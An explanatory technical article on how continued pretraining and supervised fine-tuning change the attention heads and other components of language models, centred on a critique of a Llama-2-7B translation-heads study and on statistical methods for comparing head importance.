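# How continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning change attention heads and other components of language models

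## Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and the parts of a model that change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building it, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code to produce a base model. Developers commonly train a base model further in two ways. Continued pretraining (CPT) trains it on the same prediction task with more documents, often from a new language or a specialist field. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

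Continued pretraining (CPT) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both adjust a network's weights, but perhaps not in the same places. Researchers who studied translation in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, reported that CPT moved the attention heads on which translation depends and that SFT hardly moved them. Judging that claim requires knowing what a component such as an attention head is, how the two kinds of training differ, and what it means for a component to move.

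### The components of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that makes its parts easier to analyze separately, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same description. The network turns each token into a vector, and each layer adds further vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

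A layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It has four weight matrices: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ and $d_h$ for the head's internal width, the head computes

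$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The query and key matrices set the attention weights $a_{i,j}$, which are positive, sum to one, and determine how much the head takes from each position. The value and output matrices determine what information the head takes and the form in which it adds this to the residual stream. After training, a head could therefore attend to the same words but pass on different information about them, or attend to different words but pass on the same kind of information.

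Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer's attention output is exactly the sum of its heads' separate outputs, which is the main reason for treating a head as a unit. Heads are less separate in some newer models because they share matrices. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, each with its own four matrices. But the 32-billion-weight version has 40 heads per layer and only 8 sets of key and value matrices, so five heads share each set, and changing one key matrix changes all five.

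The MLP block processes each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})W_{\mathrm{out}}$, where $g$ is a non-linear function applied to each number individually. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the block's neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, so are the logits:

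$$\mathrm{logits} = \Big(x^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{head}(x) + \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathrm{MLP}(x)\Big) W_U .$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the token's original vector. Because the stream is a sum, each head, MLP layer and neuron has a direct contribution to the score of, for example, the correct French word. Transformers also rescale the stream at several points, so the sum is exact only if that scaling is held fixed.

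Much of the research on components is about attention heads rather than MLP layers, partly because heads are more convenient to study. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with small transformers that had no MLP layers, and called the omission a major weakness. A finding that heads barely changed during training doesn't show how much the rest of the network changed.

### One loss, two ways of counting tokens

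For a training text of $N$ tokens, the CPT loss is the average cross-entropy of the next token:

$$L_{\mathrm{CPT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token that actually came next. SFT keeps this formula and restricts the sum. For pairs of a prompt $P_i$ and a response $R_i$ with tokens $r_{i,1}, r_{i,2}, \dots$, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional form as

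$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |R_i|}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}).$$

Take the prompt "Translate into French: The cat sleeps" and the answer "Le chat dort". CPT on this text would penalise the model for giving "cat" a low probability after "The", and "chat" a low probability after "Le". SFT would penalise only errors in the French. The English words still affect the update, because the model uses them to predict the French, and the gradient (the signal that determines how each weight should change) flows back through the attention heads to the prompt.

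Chatterjee and colleagues express both losses as one weighted loss, with weight $\lambda_p$ on prompt tokens and $\lambda_r$ on response tokens. Setting $(\lambda_p, \lambda_r)$ to $(0, 1)$ gives conventional SFT, and $(1, 1)$ gives the CPT loss on the same pairs. They trained five models on three datasets with many settings of the weights. Judged by average benchmark score, $(0, 1)$ was never the best setting, and $(1, 1)$ was best in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain came with Mistral-7B on a set of 52,000 pairs, where the average score rose from 53.24 with the conventional loss to 64.02 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They chose the best weights using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain, so the gain is probably overstated. Still, changing which tokens count toward the loss can alter a model noticeably even when the data stay the same.

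Developers also differ in how they weight tokens in the training loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, describe a zero weight on the prompt as common, but note that some commercial fine-tuning services have accepted fractional weights. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that leaves out control tokens as well as the user's instructions. Anyone comparing two training runs has to check which tokens were masked or down-weighted. For this reason, *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares two kinds of answer for teaching mathematics in Bangla, used identical masking in both conditions.

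The data also differ less sharply than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining, a CPT stage that follows the main pretraining run. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) ran CPT on several kinds of text, including a mixture of instruction data.

### Budgets

In practice, CPT and SFT usually differ most in the amount of training. Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on 10 to 50 billion tokens during CPT, and *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) used 20 billion to extend the context of Olmo 3 7B. SFT datasets can be far smaller. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) used 6,000 examples per task to fine-tune for single tasks, and a general mixture of instructions for instruction tuning, the general-purpose form of SFT.

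| Run | Training data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining (Ettinger and colleagues) | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Olmo 3 7B, midtraining (Ettinger and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Olmo 3 7B, long-context training (Ettinger and colleagues) | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
| OLMo 2, CPT (Borodin and colleagues) | 10 to 50 billion tokens | final value from pretraining |
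| SFT on LIMA (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 1,000 pairs, 5 passes | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SFT on part of Tülu-v2 (Chatterjee and colleagues) | 150,000 pairs, 1 pass | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Instruction tuning on Tülu-v2 (Sun and Dredze) | whole mixture, 5 passes | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate scales the size of each update. Chatterjee and colleagues used a lower rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for Mistral-7B. CPT recipes also differ in their learning rates. Borodin and colleagues started at the value where pretraining had ended and lowered it to zero, whereas the Olmo 3 7B recipe raised the rate to about seven times that value before lowering it.

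The Adam family of optimisers, which is standard for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run roughly limits how far a weight can move. Olmo 3 7B's midtraining took about 47,700 steps, and its learning rates add up to about 4.9. SFT on 150,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 2,340 steps, and the sum is about 0.023. The limit for the CPT run is thus around 200 times as large. In practice, weights move back and forth and end up far short of either limit, but a comparison of two such runs would probably find larger weight changes after CPT even if the kind of training had no influence.

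SFT can also involve a lot of training. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned for 12 passes over about 25 billion tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total, three times as many as in Olmo 3's midtraining. (This model learns to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next one, so its loss differs from the two above.) Even a small run can have large effects on behaviour. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on classification tasks, scores on text-generation tasks fell by 61.4% on average.

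### Base, SFT and instruct models

Released chat models have usually had more training than SFT alone. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer), then reinforcement learning. If some heads differ between a base model and an instruct model, any or all of these stages could be responsible, so the comparison alone doesn't show that SFT caused the difference.

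Du, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing the base model separately with an instruct model and with a model that has had only SFT. This is a clear improvement, but their SFT model for Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the public Tulu 3 data and is not an intermediate stage of Meta's own instruct model. The SFT and instruct models therefore differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in the later stages. Olmo 3 allows a more controlled comparison because its developers have released checkpoints from every stage of one line of training.

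*Which Long Documents Matter?* tested its Olmo 3 models after CPT followed by SFT, so the tested weights reflect both. Even a base model may have been trained on a good deal of instruction data, as Olmo 3's was during midtraining.

### Weights, activity and causal importance

A component shift is a change in how weight updates, activity or causal importance are spread over a model's heads, MLP layers and neurons. Calling this a "distributional shift" can mislead, because in machine learning that term usually means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training set. CPT on Icelandic changes the data, but experiments are needed to show whether it also causes a component shift among the heads.

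The simplest way to measure a change in weights is to subtract the base model's matrix from the trained model's, $\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{trained}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$, and compute the size of the difference, often as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). This requires no prompts, but the result alone gives no information about any task.

Activity is what a component does on given inputs. A researcher runs the models from before and after training on the same prompts and compares the attention weights, the vectors that each head adds to the residual stream, or the neuron activations. The results may differ for other prompts. A head's activity can change even if its own weights stay fixed, because its input comes from earlier layers that training may have altered.

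A component's causal importance is how much the model's output changes when the component is interfered with. Activation patching, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, replaces the component's activity during a run with another value and measures how much the prediction changes. The new value can be zero, random noise, an average over many prompts, or the component's activity on a contrasting prompt. Path patching, which the Llama-2-7B translation study used, limits the replacement to chosen routes through the network. Du and colleagues used a related test on whole residual-stream states. They copied the state at one layer and token from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and checked whether the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

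Such tests have known weaknesses. Inserting zeros or noise can push the network into states it never reaches on real text. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one, so an important head may look dispensable. Ferrando and colleagues discuss this effect as self-repair. They also cite earlier work in which researchers removed a large share of a model's heads with little harm to its performance. Many heads may therefore have near-zero importance for any one task before further training begins, and large changes to their weights need not affect that task.

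An invented example shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose a head has an internal width of two, and its value and output matrices both start as the identity matrix. Training rotates the value matrix by 90 degrees in one direction and the output matrix by 90 degrees in the other. Each matrix has now changed by about 141% of its own size. But only their product affects the head's output, and the two rotations cancel in that product, so the head does exactly what it did before on every prompt. If the rest of the network is unchanged, the head's causal importance is unchanged too. Training is unlikely to produce rotations that cancel so exactly. A more ordinary case would be a head that changes how it handles computer code but still treats French as before.

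Now suppose that training leaves another head's weights unchanged. On a translation prompt, the head adds 2 units along some direction of the residual stream, and on a contrasting prompt it adds none. Before training, no later component responds to that direction, so replacing the head's output on the translation prompt with its output on the contrasting prompt has no effect on the logits. Training alters a neuron in a later MLP layer so that it adds 1.5 to the correct token's logit for each unit along that direction. The same patch now lowers that logit by 3. The head has become important even though its weights and activity haven't changed.

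Borodin and colleagues found something like the first case in real models. After CPT, they could reset up to 60% of the attention heads to their pretraining weights without a significant loss of quality on the new domain. The reset heads stayed in the network with their old weights, so the test measures whether the changes to those heads mattered, not whether the heads themselves did. A head that is vital to a task both before and after training could still be reset without much loss.

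## Translation heads in Llama-2-7B after each kind of training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* that translation depends mostly on a small share of a model's components. Some heads pick out the source word, some the cue for a translation, and some positional information. Certain MLP layers then combine these into an intermediate form close to English, from which the model produces the target word. The preprint also compares the important heads in Llama-2-7B after continued pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, and is the source of the claim about the two kinds of training. The comparison concerns the heads' causal importance, so it depends heavily on how the preprint measures that.

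### Path patching on single words

The test task is to translate one word. Zhang and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are one token long and have a one-token English translation, so the model produces the whole translation in a single prediction. They found 139 words, mostly nouns, and built similar sets of 115 to 120 words for German, Russian and French.

Each translation prompt has a contrasting partner with nearly the same form. The prompt "English: cloud - 中文:" (中文 means "Chinese") calls for the Chinese word for cloud, whereas "English: cloud - Nothing:" calls for no translation at all. Path patching then takes four steps:

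1. Run the model on the translation prompt, and record every head's output and the logit $y$ of the correct Chinese word.
2. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and record the heads' outputs again.
3. Run the translation prompt once more, but give one head its output from the contrasting prompt. Hold all the other heads at their values from step 1, and let the MLP layers recompute theirs.
4. Record the new logit of the correct word, $\tilde{y}$.

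The importance of head $h$ is the relative change in the logit, averaged over the $n$ prompt pairs:

$$\delta_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\tilde{y}_k - y_k}{y_k}.$$

A negative value means the head normally raises the correct word's logit. In the preprint, a head counts as crucial if patching it changes the logit by more than 1%.

Because the other heads are held fixed, the test measures only the effect a head has on the output through the residual stream and the MLP layers. It excludes anything that later heads do with the head's output. Since only attention moves information between positions, only the head's output at the last token can affect the score. A head that adds information at the position of the word "cloud", for later heads to use, would score zero however much the translation depended on it. So the crucial heads are those that matter near the end, and there may be other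 important heads earlier in the model.

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Fewer than 5% of its components were crucial, and the crucial heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Crucial components were similarly sparse in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with important heads in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues checked their selection of crucial heads by knocking heads out with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts. This removes what the head contributes about the particular prompt but keeps its output at a typical size. Accuracy on the word task fell sharply as they knocked out more of the crucial heads, but hardly changed when they knocked out random ones. This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B uses these heads for this task before further training, but it doesn't test the comparison between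 CPT and SFT.

### The comparison after CPT and SFT

The preprint's CPT data was 1 billion tokens from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text. Its SFT data was the validation sets from the 2017 to 2022 rounds of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The comparison covers only English-to-Chinese translation.

The results are heatmaps in which each square is a head and its colour shows the head's importance. Zhang and colleagues concluded from them that CPT had produced "significant distributional shifts" in the crucial heads and that SFT had changed them minimally. "Significant" is a visual judgement here, because the preprint gives no count of how many crucial heads stayed the same, no correlation between the maps and no statistical test. It also has no control for the difference in the amount or kind of training data.

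Percentage change in a logit is also an awkward measure for comparing different models. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes these percentages but leaves the probabilities the same. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 20 and patching a head lowers it by 0.15. That is a change of 0.75%, so the head doesn't count as crucial. If further training then lowers every logit by 8, the model makes the same predictions and the head has the same effect on them, but 0.15 is 1.25% of 12, so the head now counts as crucial. CPT could in principle produce new squares on the heatmap this way. Measuring the gap between the correct word's logit and a wrong word's would rule this out.

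Because a head's score is its contribution as a percentage of the correct word's logit, the score can stay the same when the contribution changes. For example, if SFT raised the logit from 20 to 25 and the head's contribution from 0.4 to 0.5, the head would score 2% both before and after, despite contributing a quarter more.

### What SFT did to translation

The preprint's fine-tuning results make the word "minimal" harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on translation pairs from WMT and from Flores-200, another multilingual collection. They compared full SFT, which updates all the weights, with SFT of only the crucial components and SFT of an equal number of weights in random components. Each run used two passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They tested the models on whole sentences from WMT 2023 and 2024 and scored the translations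 with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, to check general knowledge.

| Llama-2-7B | English to Chinese, BLEU | MMLU | Chinese to English, BLEU | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.0 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 45.9 |
| Full SFT | 30.3 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 42.6 |
| SFT of crucial components | 30.7 | 46.2 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
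| SFT of random components | 26.4 | 46.1 | 16.9 | 45.9 |

Full SFT raised the English-to-Chinese BLEU score, the direction shown in the heatmaps, by 13.3 points and lowered the MMLU score by 5.7 points. These are large changes in behaviour for training that supposedly left the crucial heads almost unchanged.

Tuning only the crucial components gave the same improvement without the loss on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of tuned heads, this time for Chinese-to-English translation. Tuning eight heads raised BLEU from 15.6 to 18.7. Tuning 32 heads matched full SFT at 20.4, and tuning 64 reached 21.3. Tuning more heads brought no further gain. Tuning all the MLP layers along with the 64 heads raised BLEU to 22.5 but lowered MMLU to 42.8. The damage to general knowledge therefore seems to come mainly from updates to the MLP layers, which the comparison of heads does not cover.

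The 64 heads are 6.25% of the model's heads, so if fewer than 5% are crucial, some of the 64 must fall below the threshold. The main results also list 0.27 billion tuned weights. A head in Llama-2-7B has about 2.1 million weights, so 0.27 billion is the size of about 128 heads rather than 64.

The English-to-Chinese result has a more serious discrepancy. The main table gives a BLEU of 30.7 for SFT of the crucial components, but an appendix table gives 27.6 for what appears to be the same model and test. The other two quality scores also differ, so a single typo doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the lower figure is right, SFT of the crucial components scored 2.7 points below full SFT and only 1.2 points above SFT of random components.

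Random components did surprisingly well from English to Chinese, recovering 9.4 of the 13.3 points that full SFT gained, or about 70%, compared with 27% from Chinese to English. Much of the English-to-Chinese gain must therefore come from something that many different heads can learn. This might include writing consistently in Chinese and stopping after the translation, which would raise BLEU considerably without improving the model's knowledge of Chinese.

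### What "minimal" can mean

SFT may have improved translation by changing other parts of the network, such as the MLP layers, while the crucial heads kept supplying the same information. This would fit both the heatmaps and the BLEU scores. But SFT confined to the crucial components was just as effective, at least in the main table, so changes outside them can't be necessary for the gain. Full SFT may still have made different changes from targeted SFT, since a change to some heads can be sufficient without being the one full SFT made.

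The heads may also have changed in ways that path patching doesn't detect. A crucial head can pass on more useful information and remain crucial, with much the same colour on a heatmap. The task may also hide changes, because the heatmaps come from single common nouns, many of which Llama-2-7B could already translate before SFT. The BLEU scores come from news and other running text, where the model has to handle word order, ambiguity and long sentences. Improvements in those skills need not affect how the model translates a single noun such as "cloud".

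One way to separate these explanations is to examine the heatmap of the model with only its crucial heads tuned, since all of that model's improvement comes from changes to known heads. If its heatmap still looked like the base model's, an unchanged heatmap after full SFT would be weak evidence that SFT had not changed the heads.

For the same reason, it doesn't follow that CPT changes a model's core capability to translate while SFT leaves it intact. If capability means translation quality, full SFT changed it a great deal. If it means an underlying ability separate from following the task's format, testing the claim would require translation scores that hold the format constant, for example by giving the base model several worked examples in its prompt. The shift after CPT is also ambiguous, because heads can change in importance when the model learns to translate better, moves the same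 function to other heads, or gets worse at the task.

### The published version

The preprint is the only secure source for the comparison between CPT and SFT. The version that Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS has a slightly different title and a modified method. Its abstract covers the sparse components, their roles and the targeted fine-tuning, but not the comparison. An abstract can leave out a result that remains in the paper, so this isn't evidence that they withdrew it.

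The new method is subspace-intervened path patching. Where ordinary path patching swaps a head's whole output, a subspace method swaps only the part that lies along chosen directions. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors for those directions, $a$ is the head's output on the translation prompt and $a'$ its output on the contrasting prompt, the patched output is

$$\tilde{a} = a + WW^\top(a' - a).$$

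Patching only along well-chosen directions leaves out differences between the prompts that are unrelated to translation, but it can also create effects that a full swap would not. Suppose a head's output has two coordinates and later layers respond only to the second. The output is $(1, 0)$ on the translation prompt and $(0, 0)$ on the contrasting one. Swapping the whole output changes nothing in later layers, because the second coordinate is zero on both prompts. But patching only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, and later layers respond to the $-0.5$, which neither prompt produces.

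A head can thus be unimportant under one method and important under the other, so heatmaps from the preprint and from the published method are not interchangeable. Even if the older method were undisputed, the contrast between CPT and SFT would need a new test with the newer one.

### From single words to sentences

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences and included Llama-2-7B among their models, so their results can be used to check the preprint's heads directly. They split translation into two subtasks, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. For each subtask, they corrupted one aspect of a prompt containing five example translations. To isolate the choice of language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into other languages. To isolate meaning, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the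 target language.

They then patched in the opposite direction to the preprint. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt $\tilde{c}$, replaced one head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token recovered:

$$\Delta_h = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{c},\ a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c}).$$

Lasnier and colleagues did this at the token where the model's predictions differed most between the clean and corrupted prompts. They measured the difference with KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

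Across 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads stood out for each subtask, less than 1% of the total. The two groups overlapped little. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, meaning that 13% of the heads in the two groups combined were in both.

For English-to-Chinese translation in Llama-2-7B, four of the preprint's five most important heads were language heads. Head 9 in layer 15, eighth on the preprint's list, was the third most important head for meaning. But the preprint's top head, head 8 in layer 31, had almost no effect in the new test.

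Language heads probably dominate the preprint's list because of its prompts. All ten of its published templates for contrasting prompts keep the source word, and six remove the target language. A head that represents the meaning of "cloud" would have a similar output on the original and contrasting prompts, so swapping its output would have little effect, while the output of a head that detects the request for Chinese would differ greatly. The maps of crucial heads before and after training therefore probably show mainly how the model selects its output language.

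The method may also explain why the top head disappeared. Lasnier and colleagues patched in an average over prompts, which would remove information about a particular word. They also measured probability instead of a raw logit. A head in the final layer that raised the logits of all words equally would look important in the preprint's test and have no effect in theirs. Both explanations are guesses without further experiments on that head.

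The direction of translation also matters. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled 1% of the language heads in Gemma-3-12B, the model could no longer keep to the target language in translations from English, and quality collapsed. Disabling the heads for meaning caused a more gradual decline. The pattern reversed for translations into English, probably because English is the model's default. The preprint compared CPT and SFT only from English to Chinese, where language heads matter most, and the result could well differ in the other direction.

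Still, results from single words carry over to sentences to some extent. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at the first token of the translation identified the same top two language heads as the more elaborate choice of position, and the leading heads for meaning also overlapped. The choice of position made little difference to how well the heads could steer Gemma-3-12B, but it mattered more in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues also found the preprint's heads useful for sentences when they fine-tuned them, but random components also gave good results for English to Chinese, which weakens the evidence for that direction.

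Lasnier and colleagues also made a base model translate without instructions or examples by adding the average outputs of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the heads for meaning to the residual stream. The translations were about as good as with an explicit instruction. Base models therefore already have much of the ability to translate, which lends some support to the idea that SFT mainly makes this ability easier to bring out. However, the experiments used only base models, so they don't directly show which heads SFT changes.

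Other methods find partly different heads. *Focusing on Language* scored heads with a single forward and backward pass and found both language-specific and language-general heads in three models, including Mistral-7B. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that match each translated token to its source token. These too were few and largely the same across language pairs, and removing them sharply reduced translation performance. But Lasnier and colleagues examined one of the same models, a small Qwen model, and the alignment heads were not among those they had found by patching.

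The difference is less surprising given that the alignment score selects heads by where they attend, while patching selects them by what their output does. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which applies the score to a Gemma model for simultaneous speech translation, first gets word alignments for example sentences from another language model. It then counts how often a head's strongest attention falls on the aligned source token, and keeps the best eight heads for each language pair. Across 78 test prompts, even the selected heads put an average of only 17% of their attention on the source text and 81% on other parts of the prompt.

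Comparing CPT with SFT could therefore give different results for alignment heads, language heads and heads for meaning. There is still little evidence on how training changes these groups. Liu and colleagues followed alignment heads through pretraining and found that their number rose rapidly, then stabilised, and that some later disappeared. So next-token training can reorganise these heads, but this happened while the model was first learning language, and CPT starts from a model that has already gone through that stage.

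*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines retrieval-transition heads, which help a model find information in one language and express it in another. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has such heads, but they are mostly dominated by English, unlike those in the study's instruct models. Training after the base model may therefore matter, contrary to the idea that fine-tuning barely affects multilingual heads, though the difference need not come from the SFT stage.

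## The comparisons needed to show that one kind of training shifts heads more

A heatmap can suggest that continued pretraining moved more heads than supervised fine-tuning did. Testing this requires a measure of each shift's size, an estimate of what that measure would be if training had changed nothing, and an uncertainty interval for the difference between the two shifts.

The translation preprint has no such numbers for CPT and SFT, but Zhang and colleagues compared heads between translation directions. In base Llama-2-7B, two directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and a direction and its reverse shared more than 70%. Measuring the same overlap between the base model and each trained model would have been a useful start. For instance, if the base and CPT models shared less than 60%, CPT would have changed the set of crucial heads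 more than switching to another language does.

### Overlap, correlation and divergence

Suppose path patching gives each of $N$ heads an importance $\delta_h$ in the base model and $\delta'_h$ in the trained model. Let $T$ and $T'$ be the sets of $k$ heads with the largest absolute importance in each. The top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of heads that appear in both sets, and the Jaccard index divides the number of shared heads by the number in either set:

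$$O_k = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|} = \frac{o}{2k - o},$$

where $o$ is the number of shared heads. When both sets have $k$ heads, the two measures contain the same information on different scales. Sharing half the heads gives an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of only 0.33.

Both measures ignore order within the set. They also count a head that slips from rank 51 to 52 the same as one that falls to last place. Because the ranking uses absolute importance, a head that used to raise the correct word's score and now lowers it can count as unchanged.

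Rank correlation takes all the heads into account. If $d_h$ is the difference between a head's two ranks, Spearman's coefficient, for rankings without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ over all heads is a poor measure of change when most heads have almost no effect on the task. If training swaps the top 51 of 1,024 heads with the 51 ranked just below them, the top-51 overlap is zero, but $\rho$ is still above 0.998. If the top 51 instead keep their exact ranks while the other 973, all with near-zero importance, reshuffle at random, $\rho$ falls to about 0.14, even though nothing that matters to the task has changed.

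*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares two fast methods for finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Both methods estimate the importance of each connection, or edge, and the paper checks their estimates against the exact results of patching in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. One check uses Kendall's coefficient, which measures how many pairs of edges two rankings put in the same order. The coefficient favoured the method that produced the worse circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, most of them irrelevant to any one task, and the better method agreed more closely with patching only on the top 50 or so.

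Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how the total importance is spread. First divide each head's absolute importance by the sum over all heads, so that $p_h = |\delta_h| / \sum_g |\delta_g|$, and compute $q_h$ from the trained model in the same way. With $m_h = (p_h + q_h)/2$,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h p_h \log_2 \frac{p_h}{m_h} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_h q_h \log_2 \frac{q_h}{m_h}.$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no head has importance in both. It detects changes within the top set. If a model's only two important heads have scores of 3% and 1% and training swaps them, the divergence is 0.19, while the top-2 overlap is still complete. But dividing by the total removes any change in overall size, so the divergence is 0 if every head's effect halves.

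Small errors also add up, because absolute values can't cancel. If 51 heads average 2% and noise alone gives the other 973 an average of 0.05%, noise makes up about a third of the total. It therefore makes sense to report the divergence together with the overlap at several values of $k$, and to list the important heads that changed sign.

### Why beating chance proves little

In an invented example, a researcher uses path patching to rank the 1,024 heads in each of a base model, an SFT model and a CPT model, and takes the top 51 (about 5%) from each. The SFT model's top 51 include 40 of the base model's, a Jaccard index of 0.65, and the CPT model's include 25, an index of 0.32.

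Two random sets of 51 heads would share $k^2/N$, or about 2.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{k(N-k)}{N\sqrt{N-1}} \approx 1.5 .$$

Even the CPT model's overlap of 25 is almost 15 standard deviations above chance. But chance is too weak a comparison, since nobody expects further training to scatter the heads at random. The overlap expected by chance also depends on which heads could plausibly appear. The preprint's crucial heads are mostly in 11 of the 32 layers. If all 51 came from those layers, random choice within them would give an overlap of about 7.4.

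Hanna and colleagues' results also show that overlap above chance means little, because even circuits for different tasks overlap considerably. They compared circuits in GPT-2 small for tasks such as subject-verb agreement and naming the country of a capital, and every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for heads and MLP layers. By that standard, an index of 0.32 between a base model and its CPT version would be low, although GPT-2 small has far fewer components, which makes accidental overlap more likely.

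A better baseline is the noise floor, which is how much the results vary when the same model is measured twice. If two measurements of the base model share 42 heads, then the SFT model, which shares 40 with the base model, has hardly shifted, while the CPT model, which shares 25, has shifted a lot.

Noise alone can make two measurements of the same model disagree on most of the top heads. Lasnier and colleagues found only 5 to 10 heads that stood out for each part of translation. Suppose 10 heads are reliably important and noise fills the other 41 places in the top 51 from heads that are practically tied. Two measurements of the same model would then share about 12 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.13. A smaller $k$ would solve this, which is another reason to report results for several values of $k$.

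### Estimating the noise floor and the difference

One way to measure a model twice is to split the test prompts. The preprint's 139 Chinese words would give halves of 69 and 70. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the base model's top heads on each half, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the trained model's. The shift beyond the noise is then

$$S = \frac{J(B_1,B_2) + J(M_1,M_2)}{2} - J(B_1,M_2),$$

averaged over many random splits and over swapping the halves. If training has changed nothing, $S$ averages zero.

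Every comparison has to be between scores from different halves of the test words. If the base and trained models are tested on the same words, their scores share some noise, and the two models can look more alike than the base model does to itself on different words. The formula should also include the trained model's own consistency between halves, because training can make head scores noisier without changing which heads matter.

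To continue the invented example, suppose the indices of 0.65 for SFT and 0.32 for CPT came from opposite halves. The base model's index with itself is 0.72, the SFT model's is 0.70 and the CPT model's is 0.56. The shifts are

$$S_{\mathrm{SFT}} = 0.71 - 0.65 = 0.06, \qquad S_{\mathrm{CPT}} = 0.64 - 0.32 = 0.32 .$$

The test should be on the difference between the two shifts, 0.26. One shift can be significantly above zero and the other not, even when the shifts don't differ significantly from each other. If they were 0.12 and 0.08, each with a margin of error of 0.10, only the larger would be significant, but the difference of 0.04 would have a margin of roughly 0.14 and so would not be significant.

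Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. The researcher draws a new set of words with replacement, uses it for all the models, recalculates every ranking and the difference, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences form an interval. The researcher should split the words into halves before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same word can land in both halves and make the halves look more alike than they are.

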